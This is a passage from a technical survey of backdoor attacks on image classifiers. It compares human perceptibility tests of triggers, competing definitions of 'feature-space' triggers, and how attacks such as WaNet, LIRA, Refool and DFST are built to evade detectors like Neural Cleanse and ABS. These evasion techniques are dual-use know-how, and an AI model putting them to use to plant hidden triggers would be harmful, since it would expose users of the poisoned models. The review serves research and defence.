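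*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) repeated this test with the same number of people and the same kind of images. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran a similar one with 224-by-224-pixel photographs of dogs from ImageNet. It also used 40 briefed participants, but only 10 triggered and 10 clean pictures per attack, for 800 answers.

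| Attack | Traffic signs, Nguyen and Tran | Traffic signs, Wang, Zhai and Ma | Dogs, Wang, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.4% | 5.0% | Not tested |
| Blended picture | 5.7% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 7.7% | 9.8% | Not tested |
| Calculated perturbation (SSBA) | Not tested | Not tested | 34.3% |
| WaNet | 28.0% | 30.9% | 35.4% |
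| BppAttack | Not tested | 49.4% | 21.4% |

The two traffic-sign tests gave very similar results for every attack included in both, so the method seems repeatable. In both, people recognised patches, blended pictures, stripes and reflections more than 90% of the time.

These results cast doubt on an LPIPS cut-off of 0.5, which would class both the blend and patch triggers as imperceptible. Blend had an LPIPS of 0.0483 on CIFAR-10 and 0.203 on Imagenette, and the patch had far lower values. Participants who were right more than nine times out of ten could clearly see the trigger, although the human tests and the LPIPS measurements used different images, and the blended patterns may have differed in strength.

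Nguyen and Tran's figures do not support their conclusion that people cannot detect WaNet's images. Participants answered correctly 72% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. They caught 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the genuine ones. The two examples they caught most often were a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Warping may be unusually easy to see on traffic signs because they have standard shapes. Participants did a little worse with WaNet on images of dogs, which have no standard outline.

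BppAttack gave very different results in the two tests that included it. People did no better than guessing on traffic signs, but on dogs they were right 78.6% of the time and recognised 86.2% of the triggered pictures. The rounding may leave bands or grain that show up in the smooth areas of a large photograph. However, the tests also differed in their participants, pictures and possibly versions of the attack, so the cause cannot be determined from these results.

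On dogs, BppAttack was also easier to recognise than WaNet, although BppAttack scored better on the image measures. On Imagenette, the dataset used by Tajalli and colleagues that is closest to these photographs, BppAttack had a PSNR of 40.6 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.0019, while WaNet had 33.3 decibels and 0.014. BppAttack's change was therefore much smaller by both measures. But a person looking for a trigger has no original to compare the picture with and must judge whether it looks natural. A slightly bent dog may pass that check more easily than a photograph covered in fine grain. Liu and colleagues compared their 24 measures with questionnaire answers and found some of the measures useful, but there was still a significant gap between measured quality and what people noticed.

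### What the participants knew and saw

In all three tests, participants knew what kind of trigger to look for, and half of the pictures contained one. If they could not find a trigger, an unsuspecting person is unlikely to find it either. But someone sorting thousands of ordinary photographs might still miss a warped sign that a briefed participant caught.

The share of images that carry triggers also matters. When triggers are rare, most of an inspector's alarms are false, as with an automatic filter. An inspector as accurate as Nguyen and Tran's participants would flag about 174 of every 1,000 clean images, so a fooling rate of 28% sounds worse for the attacker than it would be in practice.

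In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 20 briefed participants to pick out the one picture with a trigger from groups of five. Their attack, InvLBA, adds the trigger while an image generator is producing extra training pictures. The test used 200 groups for each of three datasets. Participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 80% expected from random guessing.

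Xiang and colleagues say that they followed WaNet's protocol, but their participants picked one image out of five, while WaNet's judged each image separately. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time in the first test and 50% in the second, so their fooling rate of 80.2% is not directly comparable with WaNet's 28.0%. Participants answered correctly 72% of the time for WaNet, well above chance, but 19.8% of the time for InvLBA, about the rate expected from guessing. This InvLBA result is good evidence that people could not see the trigger. Image size made little difference for InvLBA, with fooling rates of 80.8% on small CIFAR-10 pictures, 80.4% on larger ImageNet pictures and 79.5% on photographs of cars.

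However, the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Xiang and colleagues argue that flaws already present in generated pictures make a trigger harder to identify. The attack was also much less reliable on some datasets. With triggers in 20% of the target class's training images, it succeeded on 98.3% of triggered images from the CIFAR-10 subset but only 39.9% of those from the car dataset.

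Showing the original next to the triggered image makes the task easier, because people can look for differences instead of judging whether one picture is natural. Liu and colleagues tested people with and without the original, and included both knowledgeable participants and novices. Their questionnaires drew more than 1,500 responses and 30,000 annotations across six datasets. They concluded that most of the attacks made changes that people could see, though half of the attacks were evasion attacks, so the finding is not about backdoor triggers alone. They tested only published attacks and had none of their own to promote, whereas in every other test that compared several attacks, the researchers' own attack did best.

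The large number of answers can also make these tests look more precise than they are. The 800 answers on dogs come from 40 people judging the same 20 pictures, so each picture makes up 5% of the total. One or two badly made triggers could shift an attack's fooling rate by several points.

### Visible objects that look as if they belong

Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that a trigger does not need to be invisible, since nobody compares a poisoned image with its original during an attack. Their attack, VSSC, inserts an ordinary object that fits the scene, such as a harness on a dog or a strawberry on a plate of food. A language model suggests objects that would look natural with the classes in the dataset. An image-editing model then adds the chosen object to each picture, with a position, size and lighting that suit the picture. A third model, which can answer questions about images, checks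 that the object is present and matches its background. The attack re-edits or discards pictures that fail this check.

One advantage of a visible trigger is that it can still work after the picture is photographed. Wang, Chen and colleagues printed triggered dog pictures and photographed the prints. With a red flower as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, VSSC succeeded on 97.6% of them. The success rate of BadNets fell from 99.6% on the original files to zero on the photographs, that of SSBA from 99.4% to zero, and that of BppAttack from 91.3% to 9.5%. WaNet still succeeded on 76.2%, but its model classified only a third of the clean prints correctly. The success rates on the photographs are all multiples of 1/42, so the test apparently used just 42 pictures. Faint triggers can also work after being photographed. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped CIFAR-10 pictures on a screen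 and photographed them with a phone, WaNet succeeded on 96%, with 98% accuracy on clean pictures.

To test VSSC on people, Wang, Chen and colleagues mixed ten pictures of dogs with inserted harnesses and ten of dogs that had really worn one, and asked participants to tell them apart. The overall fooling rate was 51.3%, about what guessing would give. Participants took 58.5% of the inserted harnesses for real and 44.0% of the real ones for insertions.

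This shows that the edited pictures looked like real photographs, but not that the trigger was hard to see, because both sets of pictures contained a harness. For the other attacks, only the triggered pictures contained the trigger, so VSSC's 51.3% and WaNet's 35.4% measure different things. The picture tests used the harness, but the figures for printed dog pictures come from the red flower, which may look less natural next to a dog.

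Whether an object seems out of place depends on the rest of the dataset. When Wang, Chen and colleagues tried a dataset with both animals and vehicles, they could add a red flower to every class, but it looked unrealistic on some vehicles. A collar suited only the animals, so they left the vehicles without a trigger. The choice of object also limits how many images the attacker can poison. When the trigger for dogs was a "food bag", so few edited images passed the quality check that the poisoning rate was 0.91% instead of the intended 10%.

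An ordinary object can also set off the backdoor by accident. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 61% or 68% of 100 photographs of real harnesses, depending on the network. An attacker could use this to trigger the backdoor without editing an image. But a user whose test photographs include dogs in harnesses might notice the same wrong answer recurring and investigate. An artificial pattern that never appears in normal photographs is much less likely to expose the backdoor this way.

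VSSC is also a dirty-label attack. In the dog experiments, every poisoned picture was labeled "Maltese dog", which would look wrong on a large hound even if its harness looked natural. The human test covered only the pictures, so it did not measure whether people would notice the wrong labels.

A test of whether a trigger raises suspicion should ideally use people who are not looking for one. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which hides logos in training pictures for image generators, came closer. Its evaluators saw 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures, mixed and shown one at a time, and answered questions as if they were deciding whether to train a model on them. The researchers counted how many pictures the evaluators flagged as manipulated. A similar test for VSSC would show people the dogs with their labels, alongside many pictures without harnesses, and ask which ones they would remove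 from the training set.

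## What "image space" and "feature space" mean for a trigger

A patch has the same pixel values in every picture, whereas a harness on a dog changes shape, colour and position from one picture to the next. Researchers often describe a trigger like the patch as working in "image space", "input space" or "pixel space", and one like the harness as working in "feature space". They disagree about where the boundary lies, partly because "feature" has two meanings in machine learning. It can mean a property of a picture, such as a curved outline or a warm tint, or the activations a network computes from the picture. One paper may therefore call an attack "feature-space" because of what the attacker does to the image, and another because of what happens inside the model.

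### A difference that varies between images

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, introduced DFST, an attack that makes ordinary pictures look as if someone had taken them at sunset. They call a backdoor attack "feature-space" if

$$\Delta(T(x),x)\ \text{is not a constant}$$

where $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger to the image $x$, and $\Delta$ is the difference it makes. They explain that this difference has to depend on the image.

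Fixed additive noise is the clearest example of a trigger the definition excludes. If the attacker always adds 16 to a certain pixel, the difference is 16 whatever the picture shows. But a patch or blended picture changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its original value. An opaque white patch, for example, adds 155 to a pixel of value 100 but only 55 to a pixel of value 200. Taken literally, the definition therefore counts patches and blends as feature-space triggers. The same patch can even fall into different categories on different datasets. In the original BadNets experiment, the corner under the patch was black in every clean digit, so the difference was constant, but it would vary across photographs because their corners differ.

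Even fixed noise passes the test on real images, because pixel values cannot go above 255. Adding 16 to a pixel of value 250 raises it by only 5.

Cheng and colleagues seem to accept that their definition is this broad, since they describe existing pixel-space attacks as feature-space attacks too. They also warn that a poorly designed $T$, such as one whose changes are linear combinations of the input, is likely to be easy to notice and defend against. Linearity could serve as a second test for separating patches and blends from more abstract triggers, since patches and blends change each pixel to a multiple of its original value plus a fixed amount.

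However, the warping attack WaNet would fail this test as well. It computes each new pixel from a slightly shifted position in the original. If that position lies a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 100 to a neighbour of value 140, the new value is $0.75\times100+0.25\times140=110$. Nguyen and Tran use one set of shifts for all images, so these weights never change, and the whole warp is a multiplication by a fixed matrix $W$:

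$$x'-x=(W-I)\,x$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves an image as it is. Every change is thus a linear combination of input pixels. Yet people found WaNet harder to spot than patches or blends, and Nguyen and Tran reported that it got past the defences they tried.

Small colour changes also show that the term "feature-space trigger" has little to do with abstraction. Adding 10 to every red value and multiplying every red value by 1.1 both make the picture redder. Only the multiplication is a feature-space trigger, because the difference it makes depends on the image, whereas the addition makes a constant difference (except where values reach the limit of 255).

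The definition also does not specify whether $\Delta$ is the full list of pixel changes or a single distance, such as $L_2$. If it is a distance, an attacker could compute a new pattern for every picture, scale them all to the same magnitude and still have a "constant" difference.

### A mask and a pattern in another space

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, needed a definition for a practical reason. Their method inspects a finished model by trying to reconstruct its trigger. Neural Cleanse and similar methods search for a mask and a pattern on the pixels, which works poorly if the trigger is a filter or a warp. UNICORN first converts the image to another representation and searches for a mask and pattern there. With $p$ for the pattern and $m$ for the mask, the triggered image is

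$$x'=\varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\varphi(x)+m\odot p\big),\qquad \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x))=x$$

The function $\varphi$ converts the image to the new representation, and $\varphi^{-1}$ converts the result back to pixels. The condition on the right means that converting an unedited image to the new representation and back must return the original.

For pixel-space triggers, $\varphi$ leaves the image unchanged. A mask of zeros and ones gives an opaque patch, and a mask of 0.2 everywhere gives a blended picture at a transparency of 0.8. This solves the DFST definition's problem with patches, because the mask and pattern are the same for every image even though the resulting changes differ.

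Wang and colleagues sort eight attacks into four spaces. They put patches, blended pictures and the stripes of the SIG attack in pixel space, three Instagram filters in "signal space", WaNet in feature space, and BppAttack, which rounds colour values, in "numerical space".

Fixed additive patterns such as SIG's stripes do not quite fit the pixel-space formula. When $\varphi$ changes nothing, the formula always replaces some share of the original pixel, whereas addition keeps all of it. The formula can approximate addition if the mask value is very small and the pattern value is far above the valid pixel range. With $m=0.01$ and $p=1600$, a pixel of value 100 becomes 115, while adding 16 would give 116. UNICORN's pixel-space formula therefore describes patches exactly but fixed noise only approximately. DFST's wording, by contrast, excludes fixed noise but admits patches.

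### Does quantisation meet the condition?

Colour quantisation seems to break UNICORN's rule that $\varphi$ must be reversible. Wang and colleagues ran BppAttack with five bits per colour value, which allows 32 levels instead of 256. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 255, every value from 95 to 102 becomes 99. Nobody can recover the original value from 99, so rounding itself cannot be $\varphi$.

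But a different $\varphi$ works. It splits each value into its nearest level and a remainder, so 102 becomes (99, +3) and 95 becomes (99, −4). This loses no information, because the two numbers add up to the original value. The trigger's mask covers only the remainders, and its pattern sets them to zero, which destroys their information just as an opaque patch destroys the pixels beneath it. Simple rounding therefore meets the condition. The actual attack also uses dithering, which spreads rounding errors to neighbouring pixels, so it would need a more complicated $\varphi$.

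### A definition that can cover everything

With enough freedom in choosing $\varphi$, any operation on an image fits the formula. Suppose that $\varphi$ attaches one extra number, a zero, to the image. The reverse function $\varphi^{-1}$ looks at this number. If it is 0, the function returns the image unchanged, and if it is 1, it applies some operation $T$:

$$\varphi(x)=(x,0),\qquad \varphi^{-1}(x,0)=x,\qquad \varphi^{-1}(x,1)=T(x)$$

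An unedited image comes back unchanged, as the condition requires. The mask covers only the extra number, and the pattern sets it to 1, which produces $T(x)$ whether $T$ adds a patch, bends the picture or repaints it as a sunset. The formula alone therefore allows any trigger that an attacker can add by a fixed procedure.

A stricter definition could also require that turning any edited representation into pixels and back preserves the edit. This would rule out the extra-number trick. But with a mask of zeros and ones, adding a trigger twice would then have to have the same effect as adding it once, because the second application overwrites the same numbers with the same values. That is true of an opaque patch and of simple rounding, but warping a picture twice usually bends it further. With such a mask, the stricter definition would therefore exclude WaNet, the only feature-space example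 that Wang and colleagues use.

In practice, they limit the search in other ways. They use two neural networks to represent $\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}$, and by default the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation. The triggered image must stay similar to the original, with an SSIM above 0.85. The activations caused by the trigger must also produce the target class whatever else the image contains. When the researchers removed this last constraint in tests on CIFAR-10 with EfficientNetB0, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94.25% to 64.56%. Finding the real trigger therefore depends heavily on constraints that are not part of the definition.

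The results still show that the type of trigger matters to a defender. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse succeeded on 92.40% of images when the real trigger was a patch, but on only 61.90% for WaNet and 55.83% for BppAttack. Triggers reconstructed by UNICORN succeeded on more than 99% in all three cases. These rates do not prove that UNICORN found the attacker's own transformation because, as Wang and colleagues note, a similar but different trigger can also activate a backdoor.

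### Fixed operations and meaningful content

*FREEEAGLE* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for detecting backdoored models without sample images, distinguishes triggers by how they relate to the image's content. It calls a trigger pixel-space if the operation that adds it is the same for every image, regardless of what the image shows. A feature-space trigger is added in feature space and is usually related to meaningful content.

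They put patches and blended pictures in the image-space group. The feature-space group includes "natural" triggers, such as a green meadow that makes a model classify a sheep as a wolf, and "composite" triggers, which mix the features of two classes, such as a car and a frog.

Filters, their third example of feature-space triggers, cause a problem. Fu and colleagues include them because the pixel changes vary from one image to another, but so do the changes made by a patch or blend. A filter can also be a completely fixed operation. For greyscale images, they use a negative filter, which turns each value $x$ into $255-x$. This is the blending formula with a mid-grey pattern and a transparency of −1:

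$$(-1)\,x+2\times127.5=255-x$$

The negative filter uses the same calculation as a blend, except with a negative transparency, which no real blend has. The calculation depends only on the pixel's own value, not on what the picture shows, so the filter should be a pixel-space trigger under the rule about fixed operations.

WaNet has the same ambiguity, because it applies one fixed set of shifts but changes the pixels by different amounts in each picture.

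FREEEAGLE's definition works better for real objects. Chen and colleagues' backdoors for face recognition used both digitally added glasses and glasses that people wore. Sunglasses pasted at a fixed position are an opaque patch. When a person wears them, their pixel values depend on the light, the camera angle and the face. There is also no original photograph without the glasses to subtract, and no operation $T$ or $\varphi$ that the attacker applied to one. The definitions in DFST and UNICORN therefore don't clearly classify worn sunglasses, but the sunglasses fit FREEEAGLE's description of a natural trigger.

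| Trigger | Cheng and colleagues, taken literally | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive noise | Not feature space, if no values are clipped | Pixel space, but only an approximate fit | Pixel space |
| Opaque patch | Feature space, if the background varies | Pixel space | Pixel space |
| Blended picture | Feature space | Pixel space | Pixel space |
| Fixed warp | Feature space | Feature space | Unclear |
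| Colour quantisation | Feature space | Numerical space | Unclear |
| Same amount of red added everywhere | Not feature space, if no values are clipped | Signal space, if it counts as a filter | Unclear |
| Sunglasses pasted at a fixed position | Feature space | Pixel space | Pixel space |
| Sunglasses worn in the photograph | No clear answer | No clear answer | Feature space |

### Classifying the attack instead of the trigger

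Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, instead use "feature space" to describe the access an attack requires, which has little to do with the trigger's appearance. Input-space attacks need access to only a small part of the training data, while feature-space attacks need control of the training process or the finished model. They put DFST in the feature-space group, along with an attack that changes the model's weights.

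They list WaNet as an input-space attack. This does not fit their own criterion, because Nguyen and Tran, who proposed WaNet, assume an attacker with total control over training.

Li and colleagues also say that feature-space attacks are generally harder to defend against, but their results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 only partly support this. An older pruning defence, ANP, left one of the three feature-space attacks with a success rate of 74.75%, but reduced DFST to 10.80% and the weight-changing attack to 0.67%. With Li and colleagues' own defence, the average success rate was about 2.5% for the three feature-space attacks and 5.5% for the seven input-space attacks. Attacks that need the same kind of access may have too little else in common for this grouping to predict how well a defence works.

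*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead calls an attack "feature-space" if it tries to make the latent representations of triggered images resemble those of clean images. One of its examples is Adap-Blend, whose trigger is a picture blended into the image. An attack can therefore have a pixel-space trigger under UNICORN's definition and still be a feature-space attack under this one.

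WaNet again counts as an input-space attack. Xu and colleagues classify it this way because its designers tried to hide the trigger in the image, though they note that its latent representations are still clearly separable. Tajalli and colleagues likewise describe WaNet and BppAttack as "imperceptible input-space attacks", and use "feature space" to mean the latent representations themselves. The two papers share some researchers, so their agreement is not independent support for this classification.

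Wang and colleagues call WaNet a feature-space attack because warping is a more abstract change than replacing pixels. The other researchers call it an input-space attack because it changes the input and its designers did not try to disguise the model's activations. They all agree on how WaNet works, but a reader who combined results from these papers by label alone would count it in both categories.

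### One meaning for each term

From here on, "image-space trigger" means pixel values that the attacker specifies directly, along with a rule for adding them to a picture. "Feature-space trigger" means a property of the picture that the attacker specifies, such as a style, a warp or an object, so the trigger's pixel values differ from image to image.

As a simple check, a trigger is in image space if the attacker could save it as an image file before seeing the picture that will carry it. Patches, blended cartoons, fixed noise patterns and sunglasses pasted at a fixed position all meet this condition. A uniform colour shift does too, because the attacker can produce it by adding an image of a single colour, such as plain red. A patch whose position varies is still an image-space trigger, since the attacker pastes in stored pixels.

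No stored pattern can reproduce a warp, because the new pixels come from the picture itself. The same is true of sunglasses that people wear, because they look different in every photograph. Colour quantisation is a borderline case. It applies a simple rule to each pixel value, but no stored pattern can reproduce it either, so it only just counts as a feature-space trigger.

"Image space" and "feature space" describe what the attacker specifies, which may differ from what the model learns. For example, Nguyen and Tran found that with ordinary training, models tended to learn the pixel-level traces of a warping trigger instead of the warp itself.

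Latent separability is how easily triggered images can be told apart from clean ones by the model's activations. It needs its own term because it depends on training as well as on the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 using the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for two well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the score was 0.507 for the BadNets patch and 0.519 for DFST, so images with DFST's sunset style were no harder to separate from clean images than those with the patch.

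An image-space trigger can also have low separability. The Adap-Patch attack uses patches but is designed to make the latent representations overlap. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, its silhouette score was only 0.050, compared with 0.355 for BadNets, and it still succeeded on 92.2% of triggered images. The gap was smaller on a second measure, based on the distance between the two distributions, with 1.91 for Adap-Patch and 2.54 for BadNets.

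## How feature-space triggers are built and what models learn from them

An attacker who specifies a trigger as a style or a warp must turn it into training images, and the model learns only from those images. The images all share the intended property, but they usually also share simpler traits, such as a colour cast or slightly blurred texture. The model may learn one of these traits instead, and the attack success rate can be just as high.

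### Photo filters

The most concrete of these triggers is a photo filter like those on Instagram. Later papers usually credit the idea to *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for scanning models for backdoors. A filter recalculates the colour of every pixel but leaves the objects in place. In principle, an attacker who can only poison the training data could use one by filtering some images and changing their labels.

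Filters work about as well as patches. Wang and colleagues put backdoors into EfficientNetB0 models trained on CIFAR-10 and measured success rates of 98.46% for the Instagram filter 1977, 99.31% for Kelvin and 98.67% for Moon, compared with 99.92% for an ordinary patch. A filter is probably easy to learn because it shifts colours in a similar way across the whole picture, so even a convolution kernel in the first layer can respond to it.

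### Reflections

In Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, the trigger is a faint second picture, like the reflection in a photograph taken through a window. Their attack, Refool, computes

$$x'=x+k*x_R$$

where $x_R$ is the reflected picture and $k*$ stands for a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. The weights in $k$ imitate three situations. If the reflection is in focus, $k$ only dims it. If it is out of focus, $k$ also blurs it. Thick glass reflects twice, so $k$ produces two dimmed copies slightly apart.

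The attacker could save any of these reflections as an image file beforehand, so each one is an image-space trigger. Refool is more abstract only because it uses many different reflections for the same backdoor. To choose them, Liu, Ma and colleagues started with 5,000 ordinary photographs. They repeatedly trained a model with 200 of these as reflections, counted how many test pictures each one made the model assign to the target class, and gave the most effective ones priority in the next round. They ran this selection only once, on German traffic signs, and used the selected reflections on every other dataset.

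Refool needs little access because the attacker only adds reflections to 20% of the target class's training images. The labels stay correct, and the user trains the model. The table compares Refool with the label-consistent attack and BadNets, using ResNet-34 models in every row except the last.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Refool | Label-consistent | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 3.16% | 91.67% | 78.03% | 24.12% |
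| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 2.31% | 85.70% | 46.25% | 11.40% |
| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 0.91% | 91.70% | 63.63% | 25.24% |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.57% | 81.30% | 78.67% | 42.86% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 3.27% | 82.11% | 55.38% | 15.77% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes, DenseNet | 3.27% | 75.16% | 67.43% | 20.14% |

The BadNets figures are far below those in other studies, apparently because here too the poisoned images came only from the target class. Plain patches are known to work badly on correctly labelled images, so the table does not show that reflections beat patches in general. The reflection attack's lead over the label-consistent attack is more informative, although it is under three percentage points on faces.

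These tests used the same reflections in training and in the attack, so they cannot show whether the models learned to recognise reflections in general or only the selected pictures. A model that had learned the general property would also respond to ordinary photographs taken through glass, and its user might notice.

Liu, Ma and colleagues think the models learn reflections as a natural kind of feature, which makes the backdoor harder to erase. When they retrained the last layer on clean traffic signs, Refool still succeeded more than 60% of the time after 15 passes through the data, while the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 20% after one pass. This supports their claim that the backdoor is durable, but doesn't show which property of the reflections the models had learned. The reflections may not look natural to people, who picked out Refool's images more than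 90% of the time in the traffic-sign tests described earlier.

### Warps and the noise mode

WaNet's trigger moves the pixels already in the picture. The attacker chooses random shifts for a coarse grid of points and interpolates between them, so neighbouring pixels move almost together and the picture bends smoothly. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker controls the training, and they report success rates of 99.86% on MNIST, 99.55% on CIFAR-10, 98.78% on GTSRB and 99.33% on CelebA. The choice of warp hardly mattered. Eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random warp, averaged 99.40%, and their rates varied by about 0.2 points.

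Nguyen and Tran's first models, trained in the ordinary way, had similar success rates but had not learned the warp. They discovered this with Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest pixel pattern that sends images to a given class. For the class "airplane" in CIFAR-10, the pattern was large and roughly airplane-shaped for a clean model, but only a few scattered points for the backdoored one. The backdoored model had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping, and Neural Cleanse flagged it.

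The traces probably come from interpolation, which averages neighbouring pixels and so softens fine texture in a similar way whatever the direction of the warp. A model can detect this softening without detecting the direction.

To remove the shortcut, they added a "noise mode" to training, which warps some images differently from the trigger and keeps their correct labels. These images also contain interpolation traces, so the traces no longer predict the target class, and the model has to tell one warp from another. The CIFAR-10 model classified 93.55% of differently warped images correctly, compared with 94.15% of clean ones. Neural Cleanse no longer flagged the models on any of the four datasets.

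This is good evidence that the models no longer relied on interpolation alone, but weaker evidence that they had learned the exact warp. The noise mode adds a separate random shift at each pixel, which makes its warps rougher than the trigger. A model that responded to any sufficiently smooth warp might pass the same test.

### Noise computed for each image

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, let a neural network design the trigger. The network $g$ takes the image as its input and produces noise to add to it:

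$$T(x)=x+g(x),\qquad \max_i|g(x)_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the attacker saves the result as an ordinary image file, rounding turns every change into −1, 0 or +1, so the trigger has to survive rounding to work on an uploaded picture. The changes are too small to see. In a repeat of WaNet's test with traffic signs, participants were wrong 50.4% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

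The attacker needs full control of training, because the generator and the classifier learn together. The generator learns to produce noise that makes the classifier assign images to the target class, while the classifier learns to respond to that noise as a trigger and still classify clean images correctly. Doan and colleagues found that frequent changes to the generator disrupted the classifier's learning, so they update the noise only at intervals, and later freeze the generator and continue training the classifier alone. Salem and colleagues had already trained a trigger generator and a classifier together in 2020, using random numbers instead of the image as the generator's input, although Doan and colleagues describe LIRA as the first work to learn both the trigger and the classifier.

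LIRA's success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Doan and colleagues also tried a harder all-to-all attack, in which the model must assign each triggered image to the class after its true one, so that a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. The success rates were then 99%, 94%, 100% and 59%, almost identical to the models' accuracy on clean images, which was 58% on Tiny ImageNet. The model has to recognise the true class before it can give the next one, so the 59% reflects the classifier's limited accuracy more than a weakness of the trigger.

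LIRA is a feature-space trigger only because its pixel values depend on the picture, and it has no meaning that a person could name. The success rate does not show how much the classifier relies on differences in the noise between pictures, since the generator could learn to produce nearly the same noise for every picture. Adding noise computed for one picture to another would directly test whether the noise still activates the backdoor.

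### The sunset style of DFST

DFST, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, changes the style of the whole picture. A training set rarely contains the same scene both in ordinary light and at sunset, so the attacker cannot simply show a network pairs of examples. CycleGAN, an existing method for image translation, gets round this by using two unrelated collections, here the classifier's training images and 250 pictures from a public weather dataset. (The pictures come from the dataset's "sunrise" class, although the paper calls the style "sunset".)

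CycleGAN trains four networks. One generator turns ordinary pictures into sunset pictures, and another turns sunset pictures back into ordinary ones. Two discriminators, one for each kind of picture, learn to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators to produce convincing results. The generators are also trained so that a picture passed through both comes back nearly unchanged. This discourages the first generator from replacing a frog with an unrelated sunset scene, because the second could not then recover the frog. The attacker keeps the first generator secret and uses it to add the trigger.

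The attacker then restyles some training images, gives them the target label and trains the model on them and the clean images. Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker controls the data, the model and the training. On a single graphics card, training the generator took about 5 hours, poisoning took 15 to 90 minutes, and the later retraining took 1 to 2.5 hours.

The table shows their attack success rates and how often classifiers without a backdoor still recognised the altered images as their original class.

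| Dataset | Model | DFST success rate | Unaltered images recognised | DFST images recognised | Filtered images recognised | Reflected images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 97.8% | 91.4% | 55% | 35% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 98.0% | 92.5% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 98.5% | 91.8% | 58% | 30% | 45% |
| GTSRB | NiN | 99.7% | 96.3% | 58% | 16% | 44% |
| GTSRB | VGG | 98.9% | 97.3% | 88% | 35% | 47% |
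| GTSRB | ResNet32 | 99.9% | 96.7% | 79% | 42% | 43% |
| VGG-Face | VGG | 85.2% | 83.1% | 81% | 56% | 55% |
| VGG-Face | ResNet50 | 92.0% | 81.9% | 74% | 64% | 57% |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 99.0% | 91.2% | 65% | 68% | 67% |

Cheng and colleagues argue from the recognition rates that DFST images look natural, and attribute the drop in recognition to the models never having seen the style in training. On CIFAR-10, however, the drop is more than 30 percentage points. Models there still recognise DFST images more often than images with filters or reflections, but on ImageNet they recognise them slightly less often than either. The comparison also depends on the strength of the other triggers, since a weaker filter would leave more images recognisable.

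A classifier's errors are a poor measure of what people notice, because a person can recognise a purple frog as a frog and still find the picture strange.

### The purplish shortcut

The models could have reached their high success rates without learning the sunset style. After the first round of poisoning, Cheng and colleagues found that a simple filter that tinted images purplish set off the same backdoor. The restyled images all had this tint, which was enough to separate them from the clean ones. ABS could detect the backdoored model because it reconstructed a linear colour transformation equivalent to the filter.

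A model could learn to rely on the tint because it is simple to detect. Suppose the style raises red and blue relative to green in almost every picture. A single first-layer filter that adds red and blue and subtracts green will then respond all over a triggered image. Once the model uses this response to predict the target label, its error on triggered images is close to zero, so those images cause little further change to the weights. The more complicated parts of the style, such as the way light falls on objects, may never affect the model's answer.

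Cheng and colleagues use a procedure they call controlled detoxification to keep the model from relying on such shortcuts. They first compare the model's activations for each clean image and its restyled version. They treat a neuron as "compromised" if the style raises its activation by a large amount relative to both its normal value and the highest activation in its layer. The second comparison excludes neurons whose activation rises only slightly from near zero.

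Next they train another network, the feature injector, to alter clean images in a way that activates a compromised neuron. If $x'$ is the altered image, the injector minimises

$$-w_1a+w_2d-w_3\,\text{SSIM}(x,x')+w_4\,\ell(f(x'),t)$$

where $a$ is the activation of the compromised neuron, $d$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, and $\ell(f(x'),t)$ is small when the model assigns the image to the target class. The weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ set the balance. The injector therefore looks for a change that activates this neuron and few others, keeps the picture similar to the original and still sets off the backdoor. When it succeeds, it has found a shortcut.

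The attacker adds these altered images to the training set with their correct labels and retrains the model. A purplish frog that lacks the full sunset style now has the label "frog", so purple alone no longer predicts the target class. The model may adopt another shortcut, so the attacker repeats the search until the injector finds nothing more or the computing budget runs out. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the first two rounds mainly uncovered colour filters, and the third something more complex.

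Like WaNet's noise mode, detoxification adds correctly labelled images that contain the shortcut but not the intended trigger. DFST has to search for these counterexamples, whereas Nguyen and Tran already knew what kind WaNet needed.

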